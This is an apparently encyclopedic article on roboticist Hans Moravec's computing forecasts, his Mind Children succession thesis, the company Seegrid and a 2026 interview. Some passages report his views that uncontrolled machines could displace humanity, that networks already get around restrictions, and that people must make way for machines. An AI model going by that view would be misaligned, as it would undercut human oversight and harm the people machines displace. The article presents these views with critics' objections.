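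Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on sensing and moving for about a billion years, and large parts of the brain are devoted to them. These abilities feel easy because they are highly developed and mostly unconscious. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. A computer therefore needs far more power to match a person at crossing a room than at arithmetic or logic.

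Others, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, made the same point in the same decade. Minsky wrote in 1986 that we are least aware of what our minds do best. By 1983 the idea was common enough for Allen Newell, another founder, to call it a myth. More recently, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and does not predict which ones will be hard.

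This led Moravec to favor building robots in stages that followed the evolution of the brain, starting with perception and movement. In a 1998 discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that Newell, Herbert Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence from the conscious surface of thought.

### From the retina to the brain

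For *Mind Children* Moravec replaced his 1970s estimates with one based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and robot vision programs performed similar operations. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation in full. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each of which reports an edge or a motion in one part of the image, and it does so about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection:

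$$10^6\times 100\times 10=10^9\ \text{instructions per second}=1{,}000\ \text{MIPS}$$

He used the same figure for the retina in both decades, but scaled it up differently.

| | 1988 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, calculations per second | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Brain as a multiple of the retina | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Human-equivalent computing, per second | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |
| The same in MIPS | 10 million | 100 million |

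In his 2004 account, Moravec said he had first scaled by the number of neurons and then by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Neither multiple follows exactly from the figures in the 1998 paper. The paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. It describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, or at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain's 1,500 cubic centimetres are 30,000 times that, so a ratio of 100,000 requires a retina with about a third of that maximum volume.

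The larger assumption is that the rest of the brain can be imitated as efficiently as the retina. Moravec called this step from nerve tissue to instructions "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. His estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second allows 1,000 for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, and said that his estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, accepted that such programs might be possible, but pointed out that if researchers must first simulate a whole brain to find them, the programs will come too late to help build the first human-level machine.

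Moravec used IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess it was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and a different guess would have made the result consistent with a much higher or lower estimate of the brain.

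If the computing power available at a given price keeps doubling every $T$ years, an error by a factor of $k$ in the estimate moves the forecast date by $T\log_2 k$ years, so even large errors change the date relatively little.

| Brain estimate too low by | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 10 years | 13.3 years |
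| 1,000 times | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |

The rate of doubling matters much more. Moravec estimated that computer power doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He said individual AI programs had 500 MIPS in 1998. Starting from there, power would reach 100 million MIPS around 2016 if it doubled every year, around 2024 if it doubled every 18 months and around 2033 if it doubled every two years. His published forecast that home computers would have that power before 2030 left room for a slowdown.

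McCarthy had said that the missing part was the programs, which this arithmetic does not address. Moravec answered that programs improve when computers do. Vision programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, follow a road at 100 and make out a rough three-dimensional scene at 1,000. General computer power had grown a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had moved to cheaper machines and stayed at about 1 MIPS. When their computers became faster in the 1990s, machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. In the 1998 discussion, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this argument implied that a few researchers with supercomputers would make faster progress than many without them. If power doubled every year, everyone would have a hundred times as much in under seven years anyway.

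### What Moravec predicted, and for when

Readers disagree about when *Mind Children* predicted human-level AI would arrive. According to the wiki page *Hans Moravec*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that Moravec had forecast it by 2010. Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, read the book as predicting that machines would equal human intellect by 2040.

Moravec wrote in the book that a humanlike machine needed 10 trillion calculations a second. He predicted that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. That ten-thousandfold fall in price over 20 years implies that computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months.

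The dates for the machines themselves are less precise. A heading reads "Human equivalence in 40 years", or about 2028, but it may refer only to computing power. The publisher's description, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, applies the forty years to machines that reason, perceive and act as well as people. Moravec also described a robot that would work beside people "in half a century", or about 2038, with far better reasoning than theirs and similar perception and movement.

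Readers who take 2010 as the predicted date therefore confuse the first supercomputer that is fast enough with the first human-level machine. Moravec recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s he no longer thought an AI supercomputer likely, and in 1998 he asked why anyone would spend $20 million on one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Readers who take 2030 as the date are right about personal computers, but in the book Moravec also predicted working robots, most clearly for the late 2030s.

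His later forecasts gave similar dates. In *Superhumanism*, an interview published in *Wired* in October 1995, Charles Platt reported that Moravec expected robots to do every job at least as well as people by around 2040. Moravec's 1999 *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robots*, also gives 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities.

| Written | Forecast | Date |
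|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Human-equivalent computing for $1 million | about 1986 |
| 1976–78 | Machines that think as well as people | 1986–88 |
| 1976–78 | The same at the price of a pocket calculator | 2001–03 |
| 1988 | Human-equivalent computing in a $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| 1988 | Human-equivalent computing in a $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
| 1988 | Robots that work beside people, with comparable perception and movement | about 2038 |
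| 1995 | No job that people do better than robots | about 2040 |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS in home computers | before 2030 |
| 1999 | A freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities | by 2040 |

Moravec told Platt that his assumptions in the 1970s had been too optimistic. In 2004 he explained that the ten-year forecast had assumed an effort like the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. But the 1976 essay puts the price of the processors at a million dollars. Between 1988 and 1998 his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold, while his date for a personal computer to match it stayed near 2030, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

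### *Mind Children*

Much of the book's argument is already in the 1978 version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. Moravec reasoned there that machines only as clever as people would still have decisive advantages, because they would be cheaper to make and maintain, could live in space, and could work as engineers on their own improvement. Communities with more machines and fewer people would grow faster. Eventually the share of people would approach zero, and a cultural but not genetic descendant of humanity would inherit the universe.

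In the book, Moravec presented this as a change in how evolution works. Humans inherit genes, but also a growing body of knowledge kept in libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. He described the result as a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", the mind children of the title (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*).

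Moravec thought people who wanted to keep up with machines could become machines themselves. In 1978 he described a procedure in which a surgeon, probably a machine, opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 neurons. The surgeon writes a program that imitates the clump and wires it in, so that the patient can switch between the neurons and the program with a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and moves on to the next, until the whole mind runs on a computer. That mind could then think a thousand times faster, make backup copies of itself, travel by radio and merge memories with other minds. Moravec expected minds to borrow so many skills and memories from one another that individuality would gradually wear away.

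The argument depends on small steps. If neither the patient nor anyone else can detect a difference after any single replacement, it is hard to say at which step the person disappeared. But the button test shows only that the patient behaves and reports as before. It cannot show whether the program has experiences, or whether a copy made while the original is still running is the same person.

McCarthy read the manuscript for Harvard University Press in December 1986. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy, 1986), he recommended publication because the book would stretch many people's imaginations, but he wanted Moravec to be franker about its wishful thinking. Ten years after their dispute, McCarthy found the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

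### *Robot*

Moravec planned a second book called *The Age of Mind*, which according to Blair was due in early 1994. It appeared as *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, dated 1998 or 1999. It mainly adds a path from the machines of the 1990s to the successors in *Mind Children*, through four generations of "universal" robots, which can do many jobs by running different programs.

Moravec had set out most of this path for Platt. The first generation of robots, around 2010, would clean bathrooms, repair cars and do factory assembly. The second, around 2020, would learn from separate monitoring programs that rewarded success and punished failure. The third, around 2030, would rehearse tasks in a simulation of the world that included people's feelings, such as an owner's anger over a broken vase. The fourth, around 2040, would match people at everything. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec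 compared the first generation to lizards. He had earlier hoped to reach that level sooner, suggesting in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make reptile-like machines possible.

Moravec predicted that robots would gradually take over whole companies, from the assembly line to bookkeeping, design and finally management. When Platt asked how people without wages could buy anything, he proposed taxing the companies to pay everyone a pension from birth. Laws built into the companies' programs would make them pay the tax. Antitrust rules would force any company that grew dangerously large to split up, and law-abiding companies would suppress rogue ones, by force if necessary.

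Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that everything would depend on how people designed it. He thought writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He also said control could fail if, for example, a company went bankrupt and left an automated research division in space with no one to supervise it. Competition among such machines would then drive their evolution without limit. In an extract kept by Elon University, he pictured them spreading back towards Earth and said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions."

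### The case for succession, and its critics

Moravec welcomed this prospect. In 1978 he had argued that people die anyway and that whatever survives of them is in their children and their culture, so they should want that culture to become as capable as possible. He thought holding it back would be suicidal in the long run, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or the death of the Sun would destroy a civilisation that was not advanced enough to cope. In 1995 he added that human brains had evolved for villages of up to 200 people and were badly suited to modern life. His remedy, as quoted by Elon University, was to "build new children who are properly suited for the new conditions".

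The critics whom Platt cited objected to this enthusiasm more than to the dates. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, said *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific" in *The New York Review of Books*, and the reviewer Poovan Murugesan accused him of "irresponsible optimism". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge praised Moravec, saying that he put other technological optimists to shame.

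In an extract from the interview kept by Elon University, Moravec responded to the charge that he was welcoming human extinction. He said robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more end humanity than a new generation of children does. He also thought robots were more likely than biological children to bring the dead back to life. But children do not usually displace their parents by outcompeting them, and in his own account of the machines in space, living people die out under pressure from their successors.

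The comparison with children also depends on the machines preserving what people value. Moravec wrote in 1978 that a machine society could keep the information in human minds and genes, and "for its own benefit probably should", because a more diverse civilisation might survive more kinds of disaster. Yet in the same essay he called the human part of a mixed society "a parasitic drag" that competition would remove, and he did not explain why competition would spare this information.

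Other critics doubted that the successors would have minds. The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed *Robot* in *The New York Times* in 1999 and found its account of consciousness incomprehensible. The book treats consciousness as an abstraction, comparable to a number. Moravec judged minds by what they do. He told Platt that a robot could be programmed to act conscious and claim to be, and that nobody could prove otherwise. In the 1998 paper, he predicted that the engineers who built such robots would be the last to accept that they had minds, because they would see only the mechanism, just as a brain does not look intelligent to a neurobiologist examining it under a microscope.

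## Seegrid and the return to public view, 2003 to 2026

### Founding the company

Moravec planned a company for several years before founding it. *April 30, 2001 update* (2001) outlines his business plan, which started from a problem with automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that followed specially prepared routes through factories. Preparing a route was so expensive and inconvenient that it was worthwhile only for stable, high-value routes. He expected a far larger market for robots that an ordinary worker could lead along a route and then trust to repeat it.

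On 30 September 2002 Moravec sent a letter seeking partners. He wrote that computers had become a thousand times more powerful at a thousandth of the price. He also told a reporter from the news site CNET that his sensors could turn existing forklifts into driverless ones. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Scott Friedman, an entrepreneur who had just sold a company, read the article and recognised Moravec as an author he had read as a teenager. He phoned Moravec and asked what he would need. Friedman, also a physician, founded Seegrid with Moravec on 20 February 2003.

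In June 2003 Moravec (2003) announced plans for three markets: transport, floor cleaning and security. In a *Scientific American* profile, *You, Robot* (2005), he said that robots would improve only through "a lot of trial and error", and that it would take an industry of competing companies to do enough of it. Carryer interviewed both founders and reported in *Automation is now* (2012) that, of the three markets, only transport had turned out to be large enough.

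In *To See the World*, Moravec (2004) explained why the time had come by describing four stages of his work and the computer speed each had needed.

| Date | Computer speed | Map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1 MIPS | About 100 points | Lost its way about every 20 metres |
| 1990 | 20 MIPS | Flat grid from sonar | Failed about every 1,000 metres |
| 2000 | 500 MIPS | Three-dimensional grid from stereo vision | Very good maps in near real time |
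| 2005 | 2,000 MIPS | Three-dimensional grid | Industrial vehicles that repeat routes |

At the 1990 failure rate, a truck driving 10 kilometres a day would fail ten times daily. Moravec had written in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that industrial customers needed robots to run for months without trouble, and that the richer three-dimensional maps could probably make this possible.

Faster computers alone did not make Moravec's approach practical. His research program of February 2002 took 11 seconds to process one view. A truck moving at 1 metre a second would travel 11 metres in that time, or 5.5 metres if the computer were twice as fast. Moravec acknowledged that without decades of technical innovations the approach would have stayed impractical for many more years, which is closer to McCarthy's side of their 1976 dispute than to his own.

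### How the vehicles follow a route

A worker teaches a Seegrid vehicle a route by taking it along that route. According to Fabricating & Metalworking's *Unparalleled ROI for Manufacturers and Distributors*, the worker also marks, usually in minutes, where the vehicle should stop or sound its horn. During this first trip, pairs of cameras photograph the surroundings, and the software uses stereo vision to build a three-dimensional occupancy grid from the pictures. On later trips the vehicle repeats the route, using the grid to find its position and the cameras to detect obstacles.

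The vehicles therefore need nothing in the floor or on the walls, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Vision* lists wires, tape and lasers among the things they don't need. Some competitors had begun to sell vehicles that mapped their routes with a laser scanner, but only at floor level. Others tracked distinctive features with cameras, which located the vehicles with limited precision. Moravec argued that vehicles could do more with a dense map, such as recognise walls, doors and people. A dense map should also cope better with change, because if someone removes a stack of pallets after the teaching run, thousands of cells belonging to the walls and racks still match.

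Teaching also makes the robot's task much easier, because a person has already chosen a safe path. Giant Eagle, a supermarket chain based near Pittsburgh, used the vehicles in its distribution centres. Rob Kuchta, one of its managers, told Fortune (2015) that a worker had to walk the route with the vehicle only once. The software made a vehicle wait at an intersection when it detected another vehicle.

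### Customers, debt and a change of control

Seegrid's first money came from military grants and contracts and from Innovation Works, a regional development organisation. Seegrid's *Trusted Autonomy for the Real World* dates its commercial mapping software to 2005 and its first driverless tractor for towing carts to 2009. In March 2008, when Friedman was chief executive, the company announced it had hired Mitchell Weiss, a robotics executive, as chief operating officer (Seegrid, 2008). It introduced the S-Kit, a set of components for other manufacturers' vehicles, in 2011.

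By 2012 Seegrid had more than 70 employees, and its customers included Walgreens and Daimler. Friedman told Carryer that the driver accounted for three quarters of the cost of running a forklift. Carryer put forklift drivers' wages at $120 billion a year, more than three times the sales of the forklift industry, but fewer than 3,000 automated vehicles of this kind were in use.

Seegrid did not sell its hundredth robot until 2015, twelve years after its founding. In the meantime it came to depend on loans, mainly from Giant Eagle. According to ABF Journal, much of this debt came due in the summer of 2014, when Seegrid did not have the cash to repay it. All but one of the lenders holding that debt agreed to wait.

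The two largest shareholders, Giant Eagle and an investment group led by former Seegrid chief executive Anthony Horbal, were also fighting over the company. The American Bankruptcy Institute noted that each accused the other of being uncooperative, and they went to court that summer. On 21 October 2014 Seegrid filed for Chapter 11 protection, the American procedure that shields a company from its creditors while it reorganises. *Robotics Co. Plans Ch. 11 Debt-Equity Swap With Giant Eagle* (Chiappardi, 2014) put its debts at nearly $50 million. Seegrid had sold fewer than 100 robots, so it owed more than $450,000 for each one. Court papers quoted in Robohub's *Seegrid files for Chapter 11 protection* (2014) described the company as "virtually, if not totally, out of cash". Giant Eagle lent it up to $3 million to keep operating.

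A Delaware judge approved the reorganisation on 15 January 2015 (Santo, 2015, *Seegrid Wins Nod For Ch. 11 Reorganization Plan*). Giant Eagle exchanged debt for shares and ended up with 40 percent of the company, according to Robohub's *Seegrid reorganization plan okayed by judge*. The judge rejected all of Horbal's objections (Springer, 2015, *Giant Eagle to assist tech company reorganize*). The dispute was about money and control, and the court did not have to decide whether the navigation worked, although better sales would have made the loans less risky.

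### What Moravec did, and what came later

Moravec contributed the original business plan and the mapping method. He was working full-time at Seegrid by 2012, and Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute later credited him with inventing the core technology in all the company's vehicles of the time. He was still chief scientist in November 2015, when Seegrid (2015) announced a new management team with Weiss as chief technology officer.

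Most of the growth came after that. Seegrid reports that its robots passed 1 million miles of driving in customers' buildings in 2018 and 15 million in 2023. These figures contradict a Carnegie Mellon University article from around 2013, which already credited the vehicles with "millions of miles". Total mileage also does not measure how often the vehicles needed help, which is how Moravec had judged his own robots.

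In 2020 Seegrid bought Box Robotics, a start-up working on detailed warehouse maps, deep learning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tom Panzarella, a co-founder of Box Robotics, is now Seegrid's chief technology officer. Lidar is compatible with Moravec's method, since an occupancy grid can combine evidence from any sensor. He had preferred cameras in 2004 because they were then the most cost-effective choice. Seegrid launched its first driverless lift truck, the RS1, in 2022 and a second, the CR1, in 2025.

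Chris Baker now runs Seegrid, and two of its six directors come from Giant Eagle. The company's history names Moravec as its founder and doesn't mention Friedman. Moravec has retired and is no longer one of Seegrid's executives.

### The plan for home robots

Moravec intended warehouse trucks to be a first step. In *Mass Market Mobile Utility Robots by 2005* he proposed to start with a basketball-sized "navigation head" that owners could fit to existing industrial machines. It would have a ring of cameras and a 1,000-MIPS computer. Income from industry would pay for home vacuum cleaners, then for home robots that could handle objects, and finally for the universal robots he had described in *Robot*.

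| Moravec's plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Navigation head for industrial machines, by about 2003 | Seegrid sold a complete tow tractor from 2009 and a kit for other vehicles from 2011 |
| Home vacuum cleaners, around 2005 | Other companies were selling simple ones by 2004 |
| Home robots that can handle objects, soon afterwards | Seegrid launched a lift truck for pallets in 2022 |
| Universal robots, some time after 2010 | Seegrid has not announced one |

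Seegrid carried out the first step, about six years late, and stayed in industry. Robot vacuum cleaners reached the market on time without Seegrid's maps, because a small machine that bumps into a chair does little harm and can turn round. Moravec had assumed home robots would need the reliable navigation that industry would pay to develop. According to 虎嗅网, he said in 2026 that his latest vacuum cleaner, made by the Chinese company Roborock, was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

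The industrial robots also still relied on fixed routes more than Moravec had wanted. In 2024, more than twenty years after its founding, Seegrid was still offering customers a compromise, introducing a feature that combines the flexibility of robots that find their own way with the reliability of guided vehicles.

### Withdrawal from public debate

Moravec kept writing for a short time after founding Seegrid. In *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), he warned that computers might come to handle most information while the old dream of mechanical servants stayed "mostly unmet", because machines still could not clean a floor or take out the rubbish. A later article about Seegrid's technology, described in DC Velocity's *Robot man*, predicted that robots' decision-making would approach that of people by 2050, rather than by 2040 as he had forecast in 1999.

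After that he largely stopped lecturing and commenting on the future, and for years he turned down people who wanted to ask him about it. In 2026, according to 虎嗅网, he explained that he had grown tired of travelling around trying to persuade people and preferred building the future to predicting it. He also liked business and staying at home.

Moravec largely withdrew from public view, but he talked to Carryer about Seegrid in 2012 and predicted, "Robotics will be the largest industry on earth, and eventually beyond earth." He stopped arguing about human-level AI shortly before the subject reached a much larger audience, and he did not respond as other people argued over what his forecasts meant.

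### The 2026 interview

In April 2026 Moravec agreed to an interview at his home in Pennsylvania, which *New York* magazine published as *Hans Moravec Was Right About AI. Is He Right About the Fate of Humanity?* He described himself as a spectator, pleased to see AI advance without having to do any of the work. He spends much of his time talking to ChatGPT about nuclear energy, starship designs and the future of AI. He thinks events are broadly following his forecast and that the rest will not take long.

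He also said that his old disagreement with McCarthy over computing power, more than anything else, had led him to write for the public.

Moravec admitted one large mistake, which was to expect that an advanced AI would consist of modules designed by people, each providing a particular ability or allowing and forbidding particular behaviour. Current language models are neural networks that develop their abilities through training on large amounts of data, without a programmer specifying each one. Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the modern form of these networks in the 1980s on the same corridor as Moravec at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec did not take the work seriously. It seemed to him to copy the outward form of a brain that nobody understood, like islanders who build a bamboo control tower and expect aircraft to land. He was astonished that ChatGPT could pass for a person in conversation.

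虎嗅网 points out that critics had made much the same argument against Moravec, who had proposed to match the brain's computing power without knowing how the brain worked. He could have seen Hinton's networks as support for his view that enough computing power makes up for incomplete understanding.

The mistake affects what he had written about control, because the laws he had wanted to build into robot-run companies depend on people being able to write a machine's motives. Moravec now says that people can't control neural networks this way, and he doubts that restrictions will work well because of the ways the networks already get around them. He concludes that people will have to make way for machines in any case.

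Moravec had faced the moral objection long before, in a debate in Germany, when Joseph Weizenbaum told him that he was in effect proposing genocide against biological humans. The audience took Weizenbaum's side. Moravec responded privately that no species lasts for ever. This is true, but it doesn't answer Weizenbaum, because a species that will eventually die out may still have good reason not to build its replacement now. The loss of control also weakens Moravec's comparison with children, since he had pictured parents who shaped their successors' motives before stepping aside. He is less enthusiastic about the subject than he used to be and doesn't want his own mind transferred to a computer, but he has not withdrawn the idea.

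### Two views of his influence

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern at first thought that Moravec's method resembled numerology and later decided that Moravec had been right and nearly everyone else had been fooling themselves. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), a list prepared for the interview with the help of AI, calls the 1988 forecast for the price of computing "remarkably accurate". But one of its questions is whether the success of language models, which have no bodies, refutes Moravec's belief that intelligence had to grow out of perception and movement.

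The AI model GPT-5.5 Pro suggested a second list on the same page, of questions about which part of the forecast was right by accident. Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a mind, but developers now also use enormous amounts of computing to train one. He expected robots to learn from physical experience, which text and images from the internet have largely replaced. These questions don't undermine his price curve, but they make it less clear that a machine as fast as the brain should appear at the same time as one that can do what people do.

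*In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) is much more hostile. Webb Wright argues that Moravec's vision of machine descendants appealed to technology executives and helped turn transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from biological limits, into something like a religion. In Wright's view, this belief gives the executives a reason to build superhuman machines whatever the risk, and they use charts of rising computer power to present the outcome as inevitable.

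Some of this influence is easy to trace. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson discussed Moravec's questions on mailing lists in the 1990s, and Ray Kurzweil's well-known graphs of accelerating technology owe a great deal to his. Moravec's influence on the people Wright discusses, such as the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, is harder to trace, because they could have reached similar views by other routes. The idea is certainly in circulation. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a recent Silicon Valley dinner at which the host congratulated his guests, who all worked in AI, on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about having biological children.
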